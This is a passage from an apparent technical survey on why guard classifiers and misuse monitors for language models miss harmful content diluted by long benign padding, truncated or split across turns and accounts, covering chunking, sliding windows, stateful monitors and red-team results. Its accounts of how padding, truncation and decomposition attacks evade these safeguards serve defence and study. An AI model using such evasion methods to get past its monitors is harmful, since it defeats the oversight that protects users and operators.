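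Sharpening helps only if the head already favours the harmful passage. If a benign token has the highest attention logit, lowering the temperature takes weight away from the passage, so Chen and colleagues sharpened only heads that favoured harmful passages at every length. Veličković and colleagues had proposed a more general version, adaptive temperature, which adjusts the temperature based on how spread out a head's weights are.

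Chen and colleagues tried four temperatures (τ) on 1%, 5% or 10% of the heads. At most lengths, a τ of 0.5 on 10% of the heads worked best. It raised average F1 at 32,768 words from 40% to 56%, still far below the 83% that the unmodified guards achieved at 256 words. Sharpening more, with a τ of 0.1 on the same number of heads, lowered F1 on the shortest texts from 83% to 79%.

For deployment, they proposed running the guard normally first and keeping any "unsafe" verdict. If the first verdict is not "unsafe", the system runs the guard again with whichever setting worked best for that length and type of text (prompt or response). On texts not used to choose the settings, average F1 rose from 64.9% to 76.4%, and the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. The system processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single run of the guard.

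In two further tests on padded model responses, F1 rose from 52% to 71% in one and from 54% to 69% in the other, while false alarms fell from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%. This procedure never changes an "unsafe" verdict to "safe", so it should not reduce false alarms. Probably some guards gave unparseable answers on the first run, which the researchers counted as false alarms when the text was benign, and then gave readable answers on the second. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing the output format rather than from better detection.

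The gains also varied widely between guards. Averaged over five tests, the scores of Nemotron Guard V2 and V3 improved by 28 and 27 points, while those of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen improved by less than 2. Sharpening requires access to the guard's internal computations, so a customer who uses a closed guard through an online service can't apply it. Chen and colleagues got larger gains by splitting texts into chunks, but this took more computation.

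### Conversation, code and Chinese text as padding

Wikipedia articles are unlike much of the text people send to chatbots, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 800 of their passages, using real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia as padding. The table gives the average unsafe recall of the same six guards without sharpening.

| Padding | 256 words | 2,048 words | 8,192 words | 32,768 words |
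|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, so the weakness is not specific to English encyclopedia articles. The numbers are rough, since each appears to come from about 50 harmful passages judged by six guards, but the difference between code and conversation is large at every length. A harmful request in plain language is much more like the other messages in a conversation than like code, so this difference fits Liu's finding that similar text competes for attention more than neutral text does. Sharpening raised F1, averaged over all lengths, by 9 to 12 points for each kind of padding.

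### Training guards on long text

The methods above leave the guard's training unchanged. The software company ServiceNow instead included texts of up to 32,000 tokens in the training data for *AprielGuard*, its 8-billion-parameter guard. The company's long-context test has 282 texts, such as incident reports, long conversations and prompts with retrieved documents. All are at least 8,000 tokens long, and 79 are over 24,000. To build the test, ServiceNow inserted harmful content or attempts to manipulate an AI system at various places in benign texts.

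In long texts, AprielGuard caught 96% of those with harmful content and flagged 1% of those without. It caught 98% of manipulation attempts, with a false alarm rate of 11%. On ordinary benchmarks, which used different texts, it caught less of the harmful content (89%). When the developers had it write out its reasoning first, the share of harmful long texts it caught fell to 78%, which is further evidence that reasoning does not reliably protect a guard against dilution.

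These results are encouraging, but they don't show that training on long texts caused them. The developers did not run other guards on this test or train a version of AprielGuard on short texts only. They also built the training data and the test themselves, so the two may share features that other long texts lack. The test also includes content that is spread out or disguised, so it does not measure padding alone.

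AprielGuard's developers compared it with other guards on a separate test of records from AI agents, which include plans and tool calls and run up to 32,000 tokens. AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe records with a false alarm rate of 2%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 46% at the same false alarm rate, and Llama Guard 3 caught 23% with a rate of 5%. AprielGuard's advantage could come from its training on long texts, but its training on agent records may have helped just as much. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe improved greatly when they added long prompts to its training, which is clearer evidence that training on long texts can prevent dilution.

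Newer guards may lack this kind of training. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a guard released in November 2026 that scores a chatbot's response token by token. They trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and report results on standard benchmarks, but none on long inputs. They also found that only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training set had any safe text before the harmful part, a gap that could contribute to dilution at any length.

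A guard trained on such data may not learn to detect harm that begins later. To test this, Lenin and colleagues wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. Their first guard flagged the harmful response and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. In the rest, it gave both responses the same verdict, apparently because it based its verdict on the prompt. They then trained a copy of the guard on new examples, in which about half of the unsafe responses began safely, and averaged its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged guard detected 47.6% of harm that began partway through a response. The copy alone detected 72.6%, but its average F1 on ordinary benchmarks was about five points lower.

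Lenin and colleagues also report that an earlier version of their system could miss harmful content after a long stretch of benign text. Their fix, which does not rely on training, is to score two windows of any response longer than 2,048 tokens, one at the start and one at the end. Together, the windows cover about 4,096 tokens.

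## Splitting text into chunks and acting on the worst score

HaloGuard 2.0's two windows leave the middle of a long response unchecked. An operator can cover the whole text by cutting it into pieces short enough for the classifier to judge reliably:

1. Split the text into chunks of W words.
2. Give each chunk to the classifier separately, as if it were the whole text.
3. Flag the text if any chunk scores above the threshold.

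This is max pooling applied to chunks instead of tokens. The operator doesn't need to change the classifier or access its internal computations, so the method also works with a closed guard model behind an online service.

A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word text. Splitting the text into 256-word chunks gives 125 chunks, and if the passage falls inside one of them, it makes up 39% of that chunk. The other 124 chunks contain only padding, and their low scores don't affect the result because the guard acts on the worst score. Doubling the padding doubles the number of chunks, but the passage still makes up 39% of its chunk. Short chunks are also closer in length to the texts in most guards' training data, so chunking should reduce the losses from length itself as well as those from dilution.

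### Boundaries and overlapping windows

A chunk boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. If chunks are W words long, a passage of m words can start at any of W positions within a chunk, and when m is no greater than W, m − 1 of those positions put a boundary inside the passage. For a 100-word passage and 256-word chunks, that is 99 of 256 positions, or 39%. In the worst case, the boundary splits the passage evenly, and each chunk contains 50 harmful words, about 20% of its text.

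That is still more than 60 times the share in the whole text, so dilution is a smaller problem than the loss of meaning a cut can cause. The first half of a request may contain only background, while the second half asks for help with "this" without naming it. Any text placed before the passage changes where the boundaries fall in it, so the operator can't count on a favourable cut.

Sliding windows solve this problem for passages up to a certain length. Each window is W words long and starts s words after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share W − s words. The last window to start at or before the beginning of a passage starts at most s − 1 words before it. The window contains the whole passage if those words and the passage fit inside it together:

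(s − 1) + m ≤ W, or m ≤ W − s + 1

Every passage of up to W − s + 1 words therefore lies completely inside at least one window, provided that the last window reaches the end of the text. The classifier processes most words about W/s times. For 256-word windows on a 32,000-word text, the figures are:

| Step between windows (words) | Longest passage always kept whole (words) | Number of windows | Words processed, relative to the text |
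|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no overlap) | 1 | 125 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 129 | 249 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 193 | 497 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 225 | 993 | 7.9 |

A step of half a window is a common choice. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for an experimental prompt-screening tool, describes chunks of up to 512 tokens that overlap by half by default. Smaller steps bring diminishing returns. Reducing the step from 128 to 64 words doubles the computation but protects only the additional passages between 130 and 193 words long. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) points out that a step larger than the window would skip some text completely.

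Longer windows keep longer passages whole for the same amount of computation, but they dilute short passages more. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the guard, gives the example of a 10,000-token input split into about four 4,096-token windows, each starting 2,048 tokens after the previous one. Any passage of up to 2,049 tokens fits whole in one of these windows, but a 100-word passage is only about 130 tokens, or 3% of a window. The guards in Chen and colleagues' test had already lost 12 points of recall at 1,024 words, and a 4,096-token window holds about three times that many words.

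Another option is to cut the text where the subject changes. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* recommends this over sliding windows for texts that change topic abruptly, and a harmful request surrounded by unrelated prose is such a text. This method would probably work less well when the padding is on a related subject, like the code repositories in Kramár and colleagues' test.

### Multiple instance learning for spam

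Spam researchers used the same rule long before guard models existed, treating a whole email as spam if any part of it was. They took the rule from multiple instance learning, a kind of machine learning in which labels apply to sets of parts, not to the individual parts. In 2008, Jorgensen and two colleagues traced the idea to a 1997 study of drug molecules. A molecule can take several shapes, and it counts as active if at least one of them binds tightly to the target protein. They had applied the idea to email a year earlier, in *Combating Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Multiple Instance Learning*.

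Their filter treats a message as a set of parts and gives each part a probability pⱼ of being spam. The message is legitimate only if every part is, so the filter multiplies the probabilities that the parts are legitimate:

P(spam) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

If one part has a 90% chance of being spam and another has a 1% chance, the filter gives the whole message a 90.1% chance of being spam, whereas an average would give 45.5%. During training, the filter adjusts how it scores the parts until the probabilities for whole messages fit the labels, so nobody has to mark which part of a training message is spam.

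Jorgensen and colleagues compared four ways of dividing a message:

- Split-half cuts the message into an upper and a lower half.
- Split-term sorts the words into three groups, according to whether they are more typical of spam, more typical of legitimate mail, or neutral.
- Split-projection compares the message's word counts with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and keeps the component of the message that points towards each.
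- Split-subtraction subtracts each of the two averages from the message's word counts.

They divided 36,674 emails, in order of arrival, into 11 batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. To imitate padding, they added up to 500 words to half of the spam in each test batch, choosing words that were much more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The table shows recall when the threshold is set so that 90% of flagged messages are spam.

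| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple instance, split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple instance, split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Multiple instance, split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Multiple instance, split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Half of the spam had no padding, so a filter with a recall of about 0.5 missed nearly all of the padded messages. If each filter still caught the unpadded spam at its original rate, logistic regression caught about 15% of the padded spam, split-half about 37% and split-term about 89%.

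The splitting caused the improvement, since the multiple instance filter behaved almost exactly like logistic regression when Jorgensen and colleagues gave it each message as a single part. When they kept only the spam-like words, the added words had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757, so the other words carry useful evidence. In an extreme test, the attacker knew the filter's training data and features and added every useful word to every spam message. The split-term filter's recall dropped to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772, while logistic regression's recall dropped to 0.057. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in practice under these conditions.

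Split-half did much worse than split-term because its parts grow with the message. If a spammer adds 500 words to the end of a 200-word spam, the upper half of the new message contains 200 words of spam and 150 of padding. With 7,000 added words, spam makes up less than 6% of the upper half. Cutting a text into two parts can at most double the harmful share, while fixed-length chunks keep that share from falling below a certain level. Spreading the added words through the message instead of putting them at the end lowered split-half's recall further, from 0.673 to 0.506. Fixed-length chunks would have the same weakness, but the attacker would also be breaking up the harmful passage.

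Split-term avoids the problem by ignoring position, which works only because these filters ignore word order. A guard model can't use this method because it needs whole sentences to judge what a text means. Operators of guard models therefore keep split-term's rule for combining the parts but divide the text by position into fixed-length pieces.

### Chunked detection with guard models

Chen and colleagues tested this method on the same six guards they had used to study attention. They cut the padded texts into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flagged a text if the guard marked any chunk unsafe. The table gives average F1 and the false alarm rate, both in percent.

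| Length of text | Whole text, F1 | 64-word chunks, F1 / false alarms | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.5 / 21.8 | 81.9 / 17.8 | 81.7 / 14.2 | 81.7 / 14.2 |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 / 30.8 | 79.9 / 24.9 | 79.2 / 20.8 | 77.8 / 16.6 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.5 / 44.3 | 79.8 / 35.2 | 79.4 / 27.8 | 78.2 / 22.2 |
| 16,384 words | 49.2 | 77.3 / 64.2 | 78.4 / 48.9 | 78.3 / 39.1 | 77.7 / 29.7 |
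| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 76.1 / 75.5 | 77.4 / 57.7 | 78.1 / 45.4 | 77.5 / 34.9 |

As texts got longer, F1 fell by more than half when the classifier scored whole texts, but by less than four points when it scored 256-word chunks. This is strong evidence that dilution and length, rather than the harmful passages, caused most of the misses on long texts.

Chunk boundaries cut many passages in this test, but this seems to have done limited damage to detection. All the text lengths and chunk sizes are powers of two, so in most of the longer texts a boundary falls inside any passage placed a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and it cuts a passage in the middle exactly in half. The guards apparently detected many passages from one piece. Overlapping windows would have kept many more passages whole, but Chen and colleagues did not try them.

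Chunk size affects benign texts more than F1 shows. At 32,768 words, the four chunk sizes have nearly the same F1, but 64-word chunks flag 75.5% of benign texts and 512-word chunks flag 34.9%, because splitting a text into more chunks creates more chances of a false alarm. F1 stays high because 58% of the texts in this test are harmful, which leaves relatively few benign texts to flag. In real traffic, nearly everything is benign, so an operator could not use a guard with either false alarm rate.

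These rates may differ somewhat in ordinary traffic. Each benign text contained a passage from a safety benchmark, and some of those benchmarks consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which would raise the false alarm rate. But the Wikipedia padding had already passed several guard models, which would lower it. The rate still rose steeply with the number of chunks, so some guards must have flagged small pieces of this filtered text.

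### Choosing chunk sizes and keeping the first verdict

For deployment, Chen and colleagues ran the guard twice, as they did for attention-head sharpening, first on the whole text and then on its chunks. The system flags a text if the guard marks either the whole or any chunk unsafe. Keeping the whole-text verdict preserves any detection that depends on several chunks together. The researchers used 70% of the passages to choose the best chunk size, or no splitting, for each guard, text length and type of text (prompt or response), and tested these choices on the rest.

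Chunking raised average F1 on the held-out part of the synthetic test from 64.9% to 82.0%, compared with 76.4% for sharpening. Unsafe recall, calculated from the published F1 and precision figures, rose from roughly 53% to 84%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. With padding other than English Wikipedia text, chunking raised F1 by 24 points for conversation, 17 for Chinese and 12 for code.

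Most of the improvement came from chunking. Averaged over five tests, the guards scored 61.8 without it, 82.2 with one fixed setting and 83.6 with the full procedure. Keeping the whole-text verdict added only about 0.1 points, so an operator could skip the whole-text run to save computation with little loss on these tests.

The gains varied greatly between guards. Nemotron Guard V2 and V3 improved by 40 points on average, Llama Guard 3 by 26 and YuFeng-XGuard by 23, but Qwen3Guard-Gen gained only 1.8 and PolyGuard lost 0.1. The last two were already robust on average over the five tests, as Chen and colleagues say, but at 32,768 words their recall on whole texts was only 33% and 50% respectively. Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores on the two tests of padded responses did not change, which suggests that the procedure left responses unsplit for that guard. On the synthetic test, where the procedure did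 split the text, its F1 rose by 4.9 points.

Two of the five tests contained only attacks, so they measure recall but not false alarms. In one, the harmful request sat inside benign text written by a language model, and average recall rose from 65% to 81%. In the other, harmful example conversations preceded the request, and recall rose from 74% to 100%. The second result is weak evidence about padding because much of the added text was itself harmful. Part of that gain also came from repairing the output of YuFeng-XGuard, whose recall rose from 11% to 100%, since 88% of its original answers could not be parsed.

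With chunking, the guard processed 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single run on texts of 256 words, and 2.9 times as many on texts of 32,768 words. It processes each word at most twice, once in the whole text and once in a chunk, so the rest of the increase probably comes from the guard's instructions, which the software has to resend with each chunk. Smaller chunks increase this overhead. The user's wait need not grow in proportion, because a system can process the chunks in parallel.

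### Input limits and truncation

Operators often have to split long texts anyway, because every classifier has a maximum input length. If a text exceeds it, the software can cut off the excess, return an error, or split the text and score every piece.

Truncation is the least safe of these options, because no threshold can catch a passage that the classifier never scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes attackers who exploit this by putting benign text ahead of a harmful request. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens covers about 1% of a 32,000-word text. Chunking takes more compute, but it scores every part of the text.

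Truncation can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a spam filter that by default read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message. Padding had much less effect on it than on the other filters, but the padding came at the end, where the filter cut it off. With 500 added words, recall fell to 0.702 when they raised the limit to 5,000 bytes, and to 0.627 at 10,000 bytes. A developer who tested only padding at the end could mistake truncation for a defence.

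Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in outside material such as a web page). According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the context window is 512 tokens, or about 400 words. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel, but the page gives no advice about overlap. NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small*, the documentation for another small classifier, tells developers to truncate the input at 512 tokens to match the training data. A developer who truncated a longer prompt without first splitting it would leave the rest unchecked.

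Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, according to Microsoft's *Text Operations*. This is about 1,700 words of English. The limit applies to version 2024-09-01 of the service, which Microsoft's *QuickStart* lists as current. *Prompt Shields*, an older Microsoft page about a related service with the same limit, warns that longer inputs cause an error.

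An error is safer than silent truncation only if the software that called the service doesn't let text through when the check fails. Otherwise, an overlong prompt gets past the classifier without being scored. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits texts of more than 10,000 characters, checks every chunk, and by default blocks the request if the Azure service fails or takes too long.

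Splitting a text only where the service requires it prevents truncation but may not prevent dilution. A 100-word passage makes up about 6% of a 10,000-character chunk. Azure's classifier may handle that well, but many of the guards in Chen and colleagues' test missed a large share of harmful passages at similar lengths. An operator can send smaller chunks than the service allows, but this takes more requests.

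OpenAI's moderation service is harder to plan for because neither its developer guide, *Moderation*, nor its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a maximum text length. The guide limits image files to 20 megabytes but gives no advice on splitting text. A developer would have to test whether the service scores the end of a long text, for example by placing a passage that it reliably flags at different positions. The guide warns that a failed check can return an error instead of scores, so software that looks only for a flag could mistake a failure for a clean result.

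OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer can send to *omni-moderation* per minute, from 10,000 on the free tier to 500,000 on the highest. A 32,000-word text is about 43,000 tokens, so a customer on the free tier would need more than four minutes to check it once, and about twice as long with windows that overlap by half.

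## Harmful content that no single chunk reveals

Chunking resists padding because padding leaves the harmful passage in one piece, so at least one chunk usually contains all or most of it. But taking the highest chunk score only detects harm visible inside a single chunk, and some harm comes from combining statements that are harmless on their own.

### Two harmless statements

Suppose a company's long report on an anonymous complaint contains these two sentences, 10,000 words apart:

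- The complaint came from the person in room 12.
- Room 12 is Maria's office.

The two sentences reveal who complained only when read together. A classifier for privacy violations might reasonably score each sentence's chunk at 0.1 and a short text containing both sentences at 0.9. With the sentences in separate chunks, the highest score is 0.1 and the report passes.

A different threshold or pooling rule would not help. In a second report, the complaint might come from room 12 while Maria's office is room 14. That report wouldn't identify anyone, but its chunks would get the same scores as the first report's, because neither chunk alone shows whether the room numbers match. The maximum, average and sum of the scores would also be the same, so any threshold that flags the harmful report would flag the harmless one too. With dilution, the right pooling rule can recover a harmful passage because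 the passage scores highly on its own, but here no chunk does.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the same failure for conversations, where the parts are turns (a user's message and the model's reply). If g(tᵢ) is the score of turn i alone and τ is the threshold for one turn, the failure occurs when the conversation as a whole is harmful but

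maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ

The definition also requires that some score based on the accumulated history exceed its own threshold, so it covers only harm that a better monitor could detect. Privacy researchers have long known that disclosures can be safe individually and sensitive in combination.

In 2026, researchers including Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*Prompt Overflow*) confirmed that classifiers with limited windows can miss harmful content spread over a long prompt.

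### Wider windows and whole-text scores

One remedy is a window long enough to hold both statements and the text between them. With 256-word windows and a step of 128, this works reliably only if that whole span is at most 129 words. Overlap can help when a boundary cuts a statement, because another window may contain it whole, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, it does not help when no window contains all the evidence.

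If windows overlap by half, they must be about 20,000 words long to guarantee that one window contains both of two sentences 10,000 words apart. The two sentences total 14 words, which is 5% of a 256-word window but 0.07% of a 20,000-word one, so the longer window brings dilution back. Dilution also affects large models. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed a coding agent's subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity as when the actions occurred alone. Inserting periodic reminders in the transcript recovered part of the loss.

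An operator could instead keep the chunks short and score them in pairs. A 32,000-word text has 125 chunks of 256 words, which make 7,750 pairs, so the classifier would process 124 times as many words as the text contains. Detecting harm that depends on three statements in separate chunks would require scoring 317,750 groups of three. Each group scored also adds another chance of a false alarm.

An approach that takes less computation is to score the whole text as well as its chunks and flag the text if any score is too high, as Chen and colleagues' chunking procedure did. In their tests, the whole-text score contributed almost nothing because the harmful passages were intact. In the complaint example, however, only the whole-text score could detect the problem.

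Scoring the whole text would probably not reliably detect harmful content split across chunks if the text is very long. At 32,768 words, the guards in Chen and colleagues' main test missed about three quarters of intact harmful passages, and two separated sentences should be harder to find. Scoring both the chunks and the whole text therefore covers intact passages in long texts and split content in short texts, but leaves split content in long texts largely uncovered.

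### Carrying a summary between chunks

A classifier can also take notes as it moves through the text. If mⱼ stands for the notes after chunk j, each step has two parts:

scoreⱼ = G(chunkⱼ, mⱼ₋₁)

mⱼ = U(chunkⱼ, mⱼ₋₁)

G is the classifier, which now scores each chunk together with the notes so far, and U is the rule that updates the notes. The system flags the text if any score exceeds the threshold. After the first of the two sentences, the notes might include "complaint came from room 12". When the classifier reaches the chunk that names the occupant, its input contains both facts within a few hundred words, however far apart they were in the original text. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

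The notes have to preserve content. A moving average of token scores also carries information forward, but a single number cannot record which room the complaint came from. A learned state with many numbers, like that of the recurrent probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), could record more. Even a simple activation probe has an advantage over classifying chunks separately, because the protected model computes its activations for "Maria's office" from all the text before it. Those activations may already reflect the connection with room 12. When the model has made such a connection, max pooling over the probe's token scores can detect some combinations that max pooling over separately processed chunks cannot.

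A summary can lose details that matter later, because the system must choose what to keep before it has read the remaining chunks. Notes limited to 200 words leave an average of fewer than two words for each of 125 chunks. The sentence about room 12 looks unimportant when the classifier reads it, so the summary could easily omit it.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) nevertheless found that summaries improved detection of misuse. Its monitor summarised individual interactions, then combined the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. The improvement was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

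A monitor may not need to keep a separate state when a conversation is short enough to read in full. Mishra and colleagues trained a small monitor that tracks changes of subject, accumulated sensitive information and the model's declining tendency to refuse. On 972 conversations with three user messages each, it reached an AUROC of 0.919. A small version of Qwen3Guard that read the full conversation reached 0.997, but a small Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695. The harmful and benign conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have inflated all these scores.

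### Monitors with narrow and wide views

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that read different amounts of the same conversations. It used harmful goals that earlier researchers had split into 3 to 13 innocuous-looking requests, and benign tasks split in a similar way. Google's Gemma 4 carried out the requests as an agent with simulated tools. The same model then acted as the monitor, with thresholds that kept the false alarm rate at or below 10%.

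| What the monitor judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the miss rate from about 22% to 4%. This is good evidence that context helps, but not that the monitors identified how the parts combined to cause harm. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the goal. For the monitor with the highest recall, this was only one conversation in six. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that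 did not directly cause harm, so some monitors may have flagged a suspicious subject before the harmful combination existed.

The conversations were also synthetic, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors. An earlier test, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, used 50 agent tasks and found that general-purpose models could distinguish malicious from benign intent with up to 86% accuracy.

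The monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78% of the harmful conversations. The agent had read the whole conversation before writing each message, so its output could reveal a purpose that no single request did.

### Reading the response together with the prompt

A model has to combine scattered facts to answer a question that depends on them. If a user asks who made the complaint, the model might reply that it came from room 12, which is Maria's office. This reply puts both facts in one sentence without any padding, so even a classifier with a short window could catch it.

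But if the model replies only "Maria", the response looks harmless without the question. Anthropic's exchange classifier, introduced in January 2026, is meant to handle both kinds of reply. It first assesses the prompt alone, then evaluates the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes, each in the context of the full conversation. The software stores the classifier's computations for the prompt so it doesn't repeat them for every batch.

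Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks that scatter a request through a prompt often become detectable once the model begins to respond. The reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that their input classifiers were already trained to block, so they could use an ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training.

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five questions, it produced an answer that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

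| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 1.0 | 1.5 |

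Anthropic describes this as cutting successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, and the rate fell by 53%. But the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Two later Anthropic systems, which also judged responses in context but first screened traffic with a classifier that used less compute, had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. Together, the three systems had 8 in 993,000, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the classifiers and some of the test conditions had changed. Experts working outside the bounty programme still found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against one of the later systems, using automated tools and substantial effort.

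The systems compared also differed in ways other than the classifier's access to the prompt. They protected different models, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that the classifier largely determines the system's robustness. A more important difference may be that the exchange classifier used a larger model to read responses than the old output classifier did. The larger model accounts for the 50% increase in compute and could also account for some of the improvement. The red-teamers used attacks of all kinds, so the results do not show how much the exchange classifier helped with split content specifically. Running the same classifier on the same split requests, with and without the responses, would test this more directly.

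### When no response contains the whole

Reading the response helps a classifier only if the response contains or completes the harmful combination. Several answers can each supply one harmless part and leave the user to combine them. A classifier that judges each exchange separately then has the same problem as one that judges each chunk separately.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this problem within a conversation. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the previous exchanges, the new message and the model's proposed reply before the user receives it, and aims to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. They argue that a monitor reading only the user's messages cannot reliably identify this point, because the same question might get either a general answer or the missing details. They trained and tested TurnGate on a dataset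 they built of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations, and report that it detects harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors and causes few unnecessary refusals. Checking each reply before the user receives it adds some delay.

An attacker may also spread the parts across different conversations or accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests across accounts. When enough moderately suspicious requests accumulate in a group, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic with ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of distributed attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred benign conversations for every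 harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% at a false alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the standard monitor. Brown and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) match requests by their likely purpose instead of relying on account information. They report recall above 76% with fewer than 0.2% false alarms. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that even a monitor that remembers earlier requests is limited by its evidence about which ones belong together.

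### Combining short and long views

A window long enough to connect distant statements is easier to dilute than a short one. A two-scale design would use short windows to select possibly relevant text, then judge the selections together. Pramod and colleagues' quotation-based monitor and Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor both separate selection from judgement in this way. In the complaint example, the selector would need to pass on only 14 words of a very long report. Because each sentence looks harmless alone, it would have to select text that scores far below the flagging threshold. It would also have to catch all the relevant sentences without selecting so much text that dilution returned at the second stage.

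To show that such a design works, researchers would have to run one test that varies the amount of padding around an intact harmful passage and another that varies the distance between statements that are harmful only in combination. Recall should stay nearly constant in both. Chen and colleagues varied the padding but kept the passages intact. Pramod and colleagues split the harmful content into parts but did not increase the distance between them step by step.

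The benign texts would need to contain similar statements that do not combine into anything harmful, like the report in which Maria's office is room 14. Otherwise a monitor could score well by flagging every mention of a complaint. The harmful and benign texts should also be the same length. Mishra and colleagues found that in one existing collection, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every benign one had a single message, so a monitor could get a perfect score just by counting messages.

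The design would also have to beat chunk scores alone and whole-text scores alone while using the same compute and allowing the same false alarm rate, which would need to be low enough for real traffic. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of benign conversations, a hundred times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. A monitor that catches 96% of misuse at the higher rate may catch far less at the lower one.

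## False alarms and thresholds on long inputs

Monitors are hard to compare at different false alarm rates, and the false alarm rate depends on input length. If a safeguard acts on the worst chunk score, every chunk of a benign text is another chance for a false alarm, so the rate rises with length even if the classifier is equally accurate on every chunk.

### How the rate grows

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a benign chunk with probability p, and its errors on different chunks are independent. It passes one benign chunk with probability 1 − p and all n chunks of a text with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it flags the text is therefore:

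P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses 256-word chunks and a p of 0.1%. The last column gives the false-alarm rate per chunk that would keep the rate for the whole text at 0.1%.

| Chunks | Words | Chance of flagging the benign text | Rate per chunk needed for 0.1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 8,192 | 3.2% | 0.0031% |
| 125 | 32,000 | 11.8% | 0.0008% |
| 400 | 102,400 | 33.0% | 0.00025% |
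| 4,000 | 1,024,000 | 98.2% | 0.000025% |

A classifier that seems excellent on short texts could wrongly flag a third of benign texts with 400 chunks, because each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. This helps explain why some max-pooled Gemini probes flagged so many long benign prompts.

A simpler formula holds even when the errors are not independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances, so:

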